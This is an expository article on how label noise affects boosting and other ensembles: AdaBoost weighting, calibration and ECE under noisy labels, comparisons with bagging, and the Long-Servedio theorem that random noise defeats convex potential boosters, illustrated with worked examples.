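# Boosting and other ensembles for estimating uncertainty when training labels are noisy

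## What do boosting, label noise and calibration mean?

Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many crude classifiers into one accurate classifier. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, and a group of classifiers that together produce one answer is called an ensemble. Boosting trains the classifiers in its ensemble one after another, each time putting more emphasis on the training examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

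Boosting has trouble when the training labels contain errors. Suppose an annotator marks a legitimate email as spam. An ensemble that classifies the email as legitimate is wrong according to the training data, so boosting makes the next members focus on that email. Researchers call incorrect labels "label noise", and they occur wherever people, old records or language models supply the labels.

Boosting began as a question in learning theory. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a "weak" learning algorithm, one that does only slightly better than random guessing, could be used to build an arbitrarily accurate one (Schapire, 2013, *Advances in Boosting*). Robert Schapire gave the first provable method in 1989, and Yoav Freund gave a much faster one a year later. In 1995 they introduced AdaBoost, which removed many of the practical difficulties and is still the standard example.

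### AdaBoost, step by step

AdaBoost takes m training examples, each labeled +1 or -1, and a base learner. The base learner is often a stump, a decision tree with a single split, such as "does the email contain the word *prize*?".

1. Give every training example the same weight, 1/m.
2. Train the base learner on the weighted examples. Its weighted error e is the total weight of the examples that it gets wrong.
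3. Give the resulting classifier a vote of 0.5 ln((1-e)/e). A classifier with e = 0.5 is no better than a coin and gets a vote of zero; one with e = 0.1 gets about 1.1.
4. Multiply the weight of every example that the classifier got wrong by exp(vote), and of every example that it got right by exp(-vote). Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for as many rounds as desired.
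6. To classify a new input, add up the votes for +1, subtract the votes for -1, and output the sign of the total.

If ten training examples each have weight 0.1 and a stump gets two of them wrong, then e = 0.2 and the stump's vote is 0.5 ln 4, or about 0.69. The two wrong examples double in weight and the eight right ones halve. After rescaling, each wrong example weighs 0.25 and each right one 0.0625, so the two wrong examples hold half of the total weight. The wrong examples end up with half the weight after every round, whatever e was. The stump just trained is therefore no better than chance under the new weights, and the base learner has to find a different one.

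Some textbooks print a slightly different algorithm. In *Boosting Algorithms* (2008), the vote is ln((1-e)/e), which is twice as large, and only the misclassified examples change weight before the rescaling. In the example above, the weights of the two misclassified examples would quadruple and the others would stay the same, so rescaling would again give 0.25 and 0.0625. The versions are equivalent because doubling every vote does not change the sign of the total.

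The total in step 6, before taking its sign, is the ensemble's score F(x). Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, defines an example's margin as this score times the given label. The margin is positive when the ensemble predicts the given label, and large when the score is also far from zero. AdaBoost lowers the sum of exp(-margin) over the training set step by step. Schapire also shows that the share of training examples the ensemble gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(e(1-e)). If the weighted error is at most 0.4 in every round, that product is at most exp(-0.02T) after T rounds, so 500 rounds are enough to leave no mistakes on a training set of 20,000 examples.

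However, those are mistakes relative to the recorded labels. Freund considers data that some rule classifies perfectly, and flips each label independently with probability q. The perfect rule then has a training error of about q, so an ensemble with zero training error has reproduced every flipped label. Step 4 does not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones.

Gradient boosting generalises the same idea to other losses, where a loss is a formula that measures how bad a prediction is. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) describes the procedure. Each round computes, for every training example, the direction in which changing the model's current score would reduce the loss fastest. It then fits a small decision tree to those directions and adds a fraction of the tree (the learning rate) to the model. With log loss, the direction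 for each example is the recorded label (1 or 0) minus the model's current probability that the label is 1. The widely used libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost do this with trees. AdaBoost follows the same procedure, because its example weights are proportional to the slope of the loss exp(-margin).

### Ensembles with independent members

The main alternative to boosting is to train the members separately and average their predictions. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each member on its own sample of m examples, drawn from the training set with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them several times, and this variation between samples makes the members differ. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also adds randomness at every split. For instance, *LWCal* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses forests of 160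 trees in which each split considers only a random subset of the input features. The size of the subset is about the square root of the total number of features.

Neural networks can form an ensemble without resampling the data, because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. Runs with different random seeds therefore produce different networks, and we can average their probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) lists this averaging among the established ways to improve a model's probabilities.

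In all of these ensembles, unlike in boosting, no member's training depends on another member's errors. A mislabelled example enters a bagged ensemble with the same expected weight as any other example, and it keeps that weight however many members disagree with its label. Malinin and colleagues point out that one can treat the trees in a random forest as separate models, but not the trees in a boosted model, because each boosted tree only makes sense as a correction to the sum of those before it. One can still train several whole boosted models with different seeds and average them, which gives an independent ensemble whose members are themselves boosted ensembles.

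### Kinds of label noise

How much damage wrong labels do depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many. The literature distinguishes roughly four cases.

- Symmetric noise: every label flips with the same probability q, whatever the example. With more than two classes, the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others.
- Class-dependent noise: the flip rate depends on the true label. An annotator who overlooks rare events will mark many true positives as negative and few true negatives as positive.
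- Input-dependent noise: the flip rate depends on the example itself, usually because some examples are harder to label than others.
- Adversarial noise: somebody chooses which labels to corrupt in order to do harm.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) illustrate input-dependent label noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. As they lower the contrast of a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout fade until mostly a silhouette remains, and "cat" becomes a reasonable label. They argue that this is the realistic case, since ambiguous examples attract more errors than easy ones. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observed that most methods up to then assumed noise that doesn't depend on the input, and *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) found comparatively little work on adversarial labels.

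*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives some idea of how much the kind of label noise matters. Khan and Misri corrupted a share of the training labels, fine-tuned a model to pick one of several named options for a text, such as which department should handle a ticket, and tested it on clean labels. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the option the model most easily confuses with the right one lowered it by 7.4. Each condition had only one training run, and Khan and Misri identified the confusable options from the test items, which they say may exaggerate the gap.

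### What flipped labels do to a probability

For symmetric noise and two classes, the effect on probabilities is simple enough to derive in two lines. Let p be the clean probability, meaning the chance that the true label is positive given the input. The recorded label comes out positive in two ways. Either the true label is positive and did not flip, which has probability p(1-q), or the true label is negative and did flip, which has probability (1-p)q. Adding them gives

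noisy probability = q + (1-2q)p.

With q = 0.2, an input whose clean probability is 0.95 has a noisy probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. The noise pulls everything towards one half, and the most extreme probabilities move furthest:

| Clean probability p | Noisy, q = 0.1 | Noisy, q = 0.2 | Noisy, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
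| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

As long as q is below one half, symmetric noise doesn't move any probability across 0.5. A classifier that outputs the more likely label therefore gives the same answers under the noisy and clean probabilities, so the noise seems harmless at first.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends this analysis to flip rates that vary with the input and the true class. Let a be the rate at which true positives flip and b the rate at which true negatives flip. The noisy probability is then (1-a)p + b(1-p), and setting a and b to q recovers the formula above. If a and b are equal at each input and below one half, the noisy probability is above 0.5 exactly when the clean probability is, even if the rate differs between inputs. If a and b are unequal, this can fail. Suppose annotators miss 30% of positives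 and never label a negative as positive. An input with a clean probability of 0.6 then has a noisy probability of 0.42, and a classifier that fits the recorded labels perfectly gets it wrong.

Label noise changes thresholds other than 0.5, even when both classes have equal flip rates. To act only when the clean probability exceeds 0.9, one has to act when the noisy probability exceeds 0.74 if the local flip rate is 0.2, or 0.58 if it is 0.4. Choosing the right threshold therefore requires knowing the flip rate at that input. Menon and colleagues also assume a learner that can represent any function of the input, which a sum of stumps cannot do, so their result does not by itself show that boosting is safe.

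### Calibration to which labels?

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state this formally in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the predicted probability and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0.

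When labels are noisy, Y can mean either the true label or the recorded one. Take again the inputs with a clean probability of 0.95 and q = 0.2. A model that outputs 0.77 for them is calibrated to the recorded labels but underconfident by 18 points about the true ones. A model that outputs 0.95 is calibrated to the true labels but will look overconfident by 18 points on a test set with the same noise. Both models classify these inputs identically. A claim that a method "is calibrated under label noise" can therefore mean either of two incompatible things, depending on whether the test labels were clean or noisy.

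A popular way to recalibrate a finished neural network is temperature scaling, which divides all of the model's scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, without changing which label it chooses. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it often the most effective of the simple remedies, at a time when networks were becoming more accurate but worse calibrated. But if the held-out labels are noisy, temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence toward the noisy frequencies. As the formula predicts, average confidence fell below accuracy on the clean test items in all of Khan and Misri's runs on corrupted labels, whereas the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. Their training procedure also fitted its temperatures on a slice of the corrupted data, though, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the network and how much from the temperature.

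The usual yardstick for all this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads with five bins:

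| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

The lowest two bins are empty, and the weighted average of the gaps is about 0.104.

ECE is an imprecise measure. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), changing the number of bins from 10 to 20 changed the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a standard multiple-choice exam by up to about 13% of its value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the estimate also tends to shrink as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. Errors inside a bin can also cancel. If a model outputs 0.65 where the frequency is 0.75, and equally often 0.75 where the frequency is 0.65, a bin covering both shows no gap. Chatterjee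 and Barber restate a result that, for a model whose outputs cover some interval of probabilities, no estimator of the unbinned error is accurate for every possible distribution of the data, however large the sample. They consider the distributions that break such estimators pathological, so small differences in ECE are less trustworthy than large ones.

Noise in the test labels adds to this. If the flip rate q is known, we can correct for it on average. In a bin where the model is right about a fraction r of the true labels, it will match a fraction q + (1-2q)r of the recorded ones, so we can solve for r. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects ECE in a similar way and notes that the correction needs only the average noise in each bin, which is far easier to estimate than which labels are wrong.

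Liu and colleagues trained random forests on nine small datasets, corrupting between 10% and 40% of the training labels and keeping the test labels clean. The forests' ECE averaged 0.188. Refitting the probabilities on held-out data with clean labels removed most of this error, reducing the average to 0.057.

### Proper losses

A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. If 70% of the pictures in a collection show cats, a model that assigns every picture a 70% probability of showing a cat is calibrated, but its output doesn't help distinguish the pictures with cats from the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore insist on reporting proper losses alongside ECE.

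A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. The two common ones are the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the label that occurred. The error rate can't measure how accurate a probability is, because it scores a correct positive prediction the same at 0.51 and 0.99.

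"True" again means true of the labels used in the formula. For inputs with a noisy probability of 0.77 and a clean probability of 0.95, a model that outputs 0.77 has an expected log loss of 0.54 on the recorded labels, while one that outputs 0.95 has a loss of 0.73. On clean labels, the first model's loss is 0.32 and the second's is 0.20. Training with a proper loss on noisy labels therefore favours the noisy probability over the clean one, and the better the model fits, the closer its output comes to the noisy probability.

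AdaBoost minimises exp(-margin) instead of log loss, but it has the same target. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) explain in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* that the score F(x) which minimises the expected value of exp(-margin) is half the log-odds of a positive label, where the odds are the probability of a positive divided by that of a negative. The formula 1/(1 + exp(-2F(x))) converts the score back into a probability. In our example, the ideal score would be about 1.47 on clean labels and is about 0.60 on the recorded labels. These values assume an ideal fit, and real boosting may produce scores far above or below them.

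### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability near one half can have two different causes. Malinin and colleagues separate data uncertainty, which comes from overlap between the classes or noise in the data, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from having few or no training examples near the input. The uncertainty about a fair coin is all data uncertainty, so a million more tosses would not help predict the next one. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a toad, it has knowledge uncertainty, which more data would fix. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble gives an estimate of knowledge uncertainty, on the theory that training makes their predictions agree only where there are data.

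Label noise adds to data uncertainty, and the added uncertainty is indistinguishable from what was already there if one has only the noisy labels. A noisy probability of 0.77 may come from an input that is positive 77% of the time with perfect annotators, or from one that is positive 95% of the time with annotators who mislabel 20% of examples. Collecting more labels from the same annotators makes the estimate of 0.77 more precise but doesn't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside information about q, such as a batch of checked labels.

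### Comparisons in place of labels

In training language models, the labels are often comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model to give each response a numerical score, its reward, that accounts for the picks. The link between the two is usually the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

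P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(reward of A - reward of B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Fitting the model usually means minimising log loss on the recorded picks.

Reward modelling is therefore binary classification, and the noise formula applies directly. If people accidentally pick the wrong response in a fifth of comparisons, a true reward difference of 3 produces a preference rate of 77% in the data, and the reward difference that best fits this rate is about 1.2. However much better one response is, the rate can't exceed 80%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4.

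### What "reliable" can mean

Calling an ensemble reliable may mean that it is accurate on clean labels, that its probabilities are correct, or that it gives a usable signal when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A model can have any one of these properties without the others. Under symmetric noise with q = 0.2, a model that learns the noisy probabilities exactly has the best possible accuracy on clean labels, but its probabilities are off by as much as 20 points. The model that answers "cat, 70%" to everything is calibrated but has poor accuracy. A model that is accurate and calibrated on a test set resembling its training data may still give the toad a 99% probability of being a cat, and no average over cats and dogs would reveal this.

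## How do wrong labels take over a boosted ensemble?

Suppose AdaBoost trains on 100 examples, 5 of which have the wrong label, and the first base learner finds a rule that gets every true label right. Measured against the recorded labels, this rule makes five mistakes, so its weighted error is 0.05 and its vote is 0.5 ln 19, or about 1.47. After the update, each mislabelled example weighs 0.1 and each clean one about 0.0053, so the 5 mislabelled examples together weigh as much as the 95 clean ones.

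The second base learner needs a rule with low error under these weights. The perfect rule no longer helps because its weighted error is exactly 0.5. A rule that reproduces all five wrong labels and also misclassifies 40 of the clean examples gets 45 of the 100 true labels wrong, which is barely better than guessing. But its weighted error is only 40 × 0.0053, or 0.21, so AdaBoost accepts it and gives it a vote of 0.66.

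One such rule does no harm yet, because the first rule's vote is larger and the ensemble still classifies all 100 examples correctly. After the second update, the 40 clean examples that the second rule got wrong hold half of the weight, and the five mislabelled ones hold 32%, far more than their 5% share of the data. Later learners can therefore still reduce their weighted error substantially by fitting the wrong labels. The ensemble changes its answer on an input once the votes against the first rule's answer outweigh the votes for it.

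How much damage this does depends on the base learner. If the later rules change the ensemble's predictions only at the five mislabelled examples, its predictions for almost all new inputs will stay the same. A stump can't be that precise, because it divides all possible inputs into two groups, and moving five examples to the other group usually moves many clean ones too.

### How much weight can one wrong label get?

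An example's weight is the slope of the loss at that example's margin m, so it depends on which loss the method minimises. Freund compares AdaBoost with LogitBoost, a variant that minimises log loss. Before rescaling, AdaBoost's weight is exp(-m) and LogitBoost's is 1/(1+exp(m)):

| Margin m | AdaBoost | LogitBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| -2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| -5 | 148 | 0.993 |
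| -10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 |

AdaBoost's weight grows without limit as the margin falls, while LogitBoost's never exceeds 1.

In the example with 100 labels, this would make little difference because all the scores have the same size. If LogitBoost scaled the first rule to minimise its own loss, the five wrong labels would again hold half of the weight. The two methods differ when the ensemble is surer of some examples than of others. If two flipped labels have margins of -1 and -5, AdaBoost gives the second about 55 times as much weight as the first, while LogitBoost gives it about 1.4 times as much. So under AdaBoost, the most influential wrong labels are those on the easiest examples, such as an obviously legitimate email that somebody marked as spam.

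According to Freund, the harm arises because a rule with the fewest possible mistakes may still have a high loss, so minimising the loss leads away from that rule. Suppose the ensemble moves the score of that email closer to zero, changing its margin from -5 to -3. AdaBoost's loss falls by 128 and LogitBoost's by about 2. Suppose the same change also moves some correctly labelled borderline emails from a margin of 0.5 to -0.5, so that the ensemble gets them wrong. Each of these raises AdaBoost's loss by 1.04 and LogitBoost's by 0.5. AdaBoost's total loss still falls if the ensemble gets 120 of these emails wrong, whereas LogitBoost's falls only if it gets three or fewer wrong.

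Freund concludes that LogitBoost is much more robust to label noise than AdaBoost, although Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had proved in 2008 that randomly flipped labels can make any boosting method of this convex type fail. Experiments give mixed evidence for LogitBoost's advantage. In *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund trained both methods on 1,600 examples of an artificial problem that Long and Servedio had designed to be difficult, using single input features as the base rules. With clean labels both methods learned it perfectly, but with 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost got 23% of the true labels wrong and LogitBoost 22%. Both stopped improving after about 50 rounds, which Cheamanunkul and colleagues attribute to the large weights on flipped examples that should have been easy. In an easier version of the problem, AdaBoost's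 error was only 2% and LogitBoost's 0% at 10% noise, rising to 12% and 11% at 30% noise.

LogitBoost has only a small advantage over AdaBoost on ordinary data. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, tested both methods on eight datasets of 540 to 1,055 examples. AdaBoost's average error was 18.3% with the original labels, 22.3% with 10% symmetric noise and 26.9% with 20%. LogitBoost's was 18.7%, 21.9% and 26.3%. The paper also tested adversarial noise, flipping the labels of the training examples that were easiest for a reference classifier. On a credit dataset, this hurt AdaBoost more than random flips did. That fits Freund's explanation, although targeted flips would probably harm many other methods too.

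### Boosting against bagging

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) is the classic experiment on this question. It compared AdaBoost with bagging and with "randomised" trees, which are trained on all the data but choose each split at random from the 20 best candidates. All three methods used C4.5, a standard program for growing full-sized decision trees. The bagged and randomised ensembles had 200 trees each, and the boosted ones had at most 100.

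On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one. Dietterich then took nine of the datasets and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. The table counts the datasets on which the first method was significantly better than the second, significantly worse, or neither:

| Noise | AdaBoost vs single tree | Bagging vs single tree | AdaBoost vs bagging |
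|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 4 |
| 5% | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 0, 3 | 1, 5, 3 |
| 10% | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 0, 4 | 1, 6, 2 |
| 20% | 3, 6, 0 | 7, 0, 2 | 0, 6, 3 |

Five percent noise was enough to reverse the ranking. At 20% noise, AdaBoost was worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets. It was also worse than the randomised trees on five datasets and tied with them on the other four.

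Dietterich checked the weights directly on a medical dataset called *sick*, in which 560 of the 2,800 training labels were corrupted. The corrupted examples soon held half of the total weight, so on average each had four times the weight of a clean example. The individual trees had error rates of about 45%.

Dietterich suggests that noise may even help bagging by making the trees more varied. Each tree's sample leaves out some of the mislabelled examples, and leaving out a wrong label can change a tree a lot. Randomised trees are all trained on every wrong label, and their variety didn't increase with noise. Dietterich had evidence that the bagged trees became more varied but did not test this explanation.

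Dietterich added the noise before splitting the data, so the test labels were noisy too. With two classes and 20% noise, this shrinks a real difference in error between two methods to 60% of its size, so the true gaps were probably larger than the measured ones. Dietterich also warns that the significance test he used produces too many false positives, so individual wins in the counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

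### The case for boosting deep trees

In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue that fitting every wrong label can be harmless, or even useful, if the ensemble fits each one in a small enough region. They call a classifier "interpolating" if it matches every training label.

In one example, 20 training points lie on a square, each with its own row and column in a 20-by-20 grid. Positive is the more likely label everywhere, so the best rule is to answer "positive" for the whole square, but 5 of the 20 points happen to be negative. An ensemble of large trees can isolate each negative point in its own cell, which matches all 20 training labels and gives the wrong answer in only 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25%. A sum of stumps can't isolate the five points this way, because each stump uses only one coordinate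 and the score of a cell is therefore a row total plus a column total. Making the score negative at the five points can also make it negative wherever their rows and columns cross, which gives 25 wrong cells, or 6.25%.

A single large tree tends to put a noisy point in a box that is too big, often a thin strip. Different trees produce different strips, so a majority vote keeps the wrong label mainly near the noisy point, where the strips overlap. Random forests limit the damage this way, and Wyner and colleagues propose that AdaBoost does too. They divided a run of 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100 and found that each block alone matched all the training labels. The whole ensemble is therefore a weighted sum of ten interpolating classifiers, and many of their mistakes cancel.

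That run used trees up to eight splits deep and 5,000 training points with 20 inputs. The correct label was the same for every point, but 20% of the training points had the wrong one. After nine rounds, AdaBoost misclassified 14.3% of 10,000 new points. The error fell to 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000, even though the ensemble still reproduced every wrong training label.

However, this is an easy test for an averaging method, because there is no boundary to learn and smoothing does no harm. The results were worse with less data. With 400 points, two inputs and again 20% noise, AdaBoost was wrong on 13% of the square after 100 rounds, while a random forest was wrong on 6%. In another simulation with 400 points and 20% noise, the correct answer depended on two of the five inputs, and AdaBoost disagreed with the best rule on 15% of new points after 100 rounds, down from 19% after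 ten.

Wyner and colleagues also used real data, but with less noise. They flipped 100 labels, between 2% and 3% of the training set, in a speech dataset of 5,404 vowels. Test error rose from 9.0% to 10.2% for AdaBoost, from 9.4% to 10.0% for a random forest, and from 10.5% to 12.6% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. On five other datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, the average increase was about 0.6 percentage points for AdaBoost, 0.5 for the random forest and 1.8 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. AdaBoost was clearly more robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but on the vowel data it lost twice as much accuracy as the random forest.

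Dietterich's boosted trees did badly even though they were large, so the difference between stumps and deep trees doesn't explain why the two accounts disagree. His ensembles had at most 100 trees, while Wyner and colleagues used up to 1,000, so his may have had too few rounds for the averaging to work. His real datasets also had up to 20% added noise, whereas Wyner and colleagues went above 5% only in simulations. A direct test would boost deep trees for 1,000 rounds on Dietterich's datasets at 20% noise, but neither study did that. For small or medium-sized real datasets with 10% or more wrong labels, Dietterich's results are the more relevant evidence, and they favour bagging.

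### Does it help to stop early?

Early stopping limits the number of boosting rounds, usually by ending training when the error on a held-out validation set stops falling. The hope is that early rounds learn patterns that many examples share, while later rounds mostly fit what the early ones missed, including the wrong labels. In the example with 100 labels, stopping after the first round would have given a perfect classifier.

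Whether early stopping works depends on the base learner. In the five-input simulation, Wyner and colleagues found that AdaBoost with stumps got worse after about 25 rounds, and after 250 rounds it disagreed with the best rule on 14.1% of the test points. Deep trees showed no such decline and reached 11.6% on the same data. In the simulation with 20 inputs, stopping at round nine would have given the worst result. Wyner and colleagues therefore recommend large trees, many rounds and no early stopping. This advice is about classification accuracy, and many rounds don't necessarily give good probabilities too.

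The validation labels are usually noisy as well. Symmetric noise doesn't change which round is best on average, but it makes the best round harder to find. With q = 0.2, a rise in the true error from 5% to 10% looks like a rise from 23% to 26%, so it takes a larger validation set to notice it. If annotators mislabel positives more often than negatives, the round with the lowest recorded error may not be the one with the lowest true error.

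### XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost

For two-class problems, these three libraries typically minimise log loss, so a single wrong label's influence has the same limit as in LogitBoost. They also shrink each tree's contribution and restrict its size, and either could change how they respond to noise.

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, ran all three libraries at their default settings on Jasmine, a dataset of 2,984 examples. On the original labels, XGBoost was 79.6% accurate, LightGBM 80.5% and CatBoost 80.9%. All three steadily lost accuracy as the noise increased, under both symmetric and class-dependent flips. So did TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, although it stayed ahead of the three libraries. The paper shows the noisy results only as curves for this one dataset, so it is hard to say how much accuracy each library lost.

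Their comparison also warrants caution because its purpose was to promote a new method, ITBoost. With the original labels, ITBoost scored 91.8% on Jasmine, 11 points above CatBoost, and Su and colleagues report that it stayed accurate even at extreme noise levels. Their noise tests on Jasmine go up to 50% symmetric flips, where a two-class label contains no information to learn from. Independent replication would be useful before anyone relies on the size of these gaps.

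Results differ on which kind of ensemble is most robust. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), XGBoost withstood flipped labels slightly better than a random forest, contrary to what Dietterich's results for AdaBoost and bagging would suggest. LightGBM performed almost identically to XGBoost. A plain gradient boosting model held up far better than both, though its starting accuracy was about the same as XGBoost's. All three are gradient-boosted trees, so the difference may come from settings such as tree size.

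The choice of loss also affects how much label noise raises the error. Mazuelas and Álvarez ran XGBoost with squared error instead of log loss, and 10% symmetric noise raised its average error from 21.4% to 23.3%. That is about half the increase they measured for AdaBoost, but XGBoost with this loss was less accurate than AdaBoost both with and without the noise.

*Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) found in exploratory runs that LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable than XGBoost to outliers, even with losses designed to limit their influence. This ranking may not carry over to classification, because a numeric target can be wrong by any amount, while a wrong label in a two-class problem can only be the other label. The flipping experiment also found almost no difference between the two libraries.

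## Does random label noise defeat every convex boosting method?

A gentler loss such as LogitBoost's does not always solve the problem, even with enough data for the correct labels at each input to outnumber the wrong ones. The experiments so far leave this question open, but a theorem by Long and Servedio settles it. They first proved it in the conference paper *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2008) and extended it in a journal article of the same title (Long and Servedio, 2010).

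### The theorem

The theorem is about convex potential boosters, which lower a loss φ(m) of the margin m step by step. The loss has to meet three conditions:

- It is convex and never increases as the margin grows.
- Its slope changes continuously and is negative at m = 0.
- It approaches zero as the margin grows.

AdaBoost's exp(-m) and LogitBoost's ln(1 + exp(-m)) both qualify. The "unhinged" loss 1 - m does not, because it falls below zero.

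The booster has a fixed set of base classifiers, each of which outputs a number between -1 and +1. In every round it picks the one whose vote would lower the total loss fastest, and sets that vote to the value that minimises the loss. Long and Servedio give this booster favourable conditions, in which it always finds the best base classifier and trains on the exact noisy distribution instead of a random sample from it. At q = 0.1, each example has 90% of its weight on the true label and 10% on the wrong one, so the booster can't overfit an unlucky set of flipped labels.

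Suppose that some weighted vote of the base classifiers gets every true label right, and that its score, divided by the total size of the votes, is at least g away from zero on every example. A booster tolerates noise at rate q if, on all such data, it eventually reaches an accuracy of at least 1 - q - ε on the true labels, for any positive ε. The theorem is that no convex potential booster tolerates noise at any rate between 0 and 1/2. For every such loss and rate, there is a set of four examples, two of them identical, which a vote of two base classifiers gets entirely right, but the booster gets two of the four wrong when trained on the noisy version. This holds for the votes that minimise the loss, and also for a booster that stops early, after any chosen number of rounds. The 2010 article adds that limiting the total size of the votes, a common form of regularisation, doesn't give tolerance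 either.

### Four points that boosting gets half wrong

We can follow the construction by hand with the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1-m)², which meets all three conditions. Each input has two coordinates, x1 and x2, which are also the two base classifiers. The ensemble's score is therefore h = a·x1 + b·x2, with no constant term. All four examples are truly positive, and g = 0.05:

| Point | Name | Copies | Score under 20x1 | Score after training with q = 0.1 | Stated probability |
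|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Large-margin point | 1 | 20 | 0.901 | 0.95 |
| (0.05, -0.05) | Penaliser | 2 | 1 | -0.039 | 0.48 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | Puller | 1 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.73 |

With clean labels, h = 20x1 gives every example a margin of at least 1, so its total loss is zero and it classifies all four examples correctly.

Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. For a score h between -1 and 1, the expected loss is 0.9(1-h)² + 0.1(1+h)², which simplifies to (h - 0.8)² + 0.36. The best score at every point is therefore 0.8, whereas with clean labels any score of 1 or more gave zero loss. Large scores now increase the loss, and under h = 20x1 the wrongly labelled share of the large-margin point alone adds 0.1 × 21², or 44.1.

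No choice of a and b gives all the points a score of 0.8, because the large-margin point requires a = 0.8, and the penalisers would then require b = -15.2 while the puller would require b = 3.04. The combination with the lowest total loss, 2.97, is about 0.901x1 + 1.678x2. It gives both penalisers a negative score, so it misclassifies half the sample. Every combination that classifies all four points correctly has a loss above 3.00.

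The large-margin point keeps *a* small, because a large *a* would produce a large loss on its flipped copies. A small *a* leaves the other three examples with scores of about 0.05, far below 0.8, and the only way left to raise any of them is through x2. Each unit of *b* raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penaliser's by 0.05. Increasing *b* reduces the loss at the puller by more than it adds at the two penalisers, until after the penalisers' scores have fallen below zero.

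The probability estimates are wrong as well as the classifications. Under the squared hinge loss, the best score h for an input is twice its noisy probability minus one, so (1+h)/2 recovers the probability. For the penalisers this gives 0.48, although their noisy probability is 0.90 and their clean probability is 1. Temperature scaling can't raise the estimate above 0.5 because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

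Exponential loss and log loss do no better here, giving the penalisers scores of about -0.037 and -0.031 respectively. LogitBoost's limit on the weight of each example therefore doesn't help it on this sample.

### Early stopping and limits on the votes

Early stopping would work on this sample. The first round adds x1 with a vote of about 0.913, which classifies all four examples correctly. The second round adds x2 with a vote of about 1.68, and the combined classifier then gets the penalisers wrong.

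Long and Servedio rule out early stopping as a remedy by rotating the points. They choose g so that the minimiser's b is only 1 + g times its a. For the squared hinge loss and q = 0.1, g is about 0.0785. Then they rotate the points around the origin until the minimiser lies along one of the two axes. The loss depends only on how the points lie relative to the votes, so its minimum rotates with them. The first round now picks the base classifier on that axis and reaches the minimum, which misclassifies half of the sample. Later rounds change nothing, so stopping early doesn't help.

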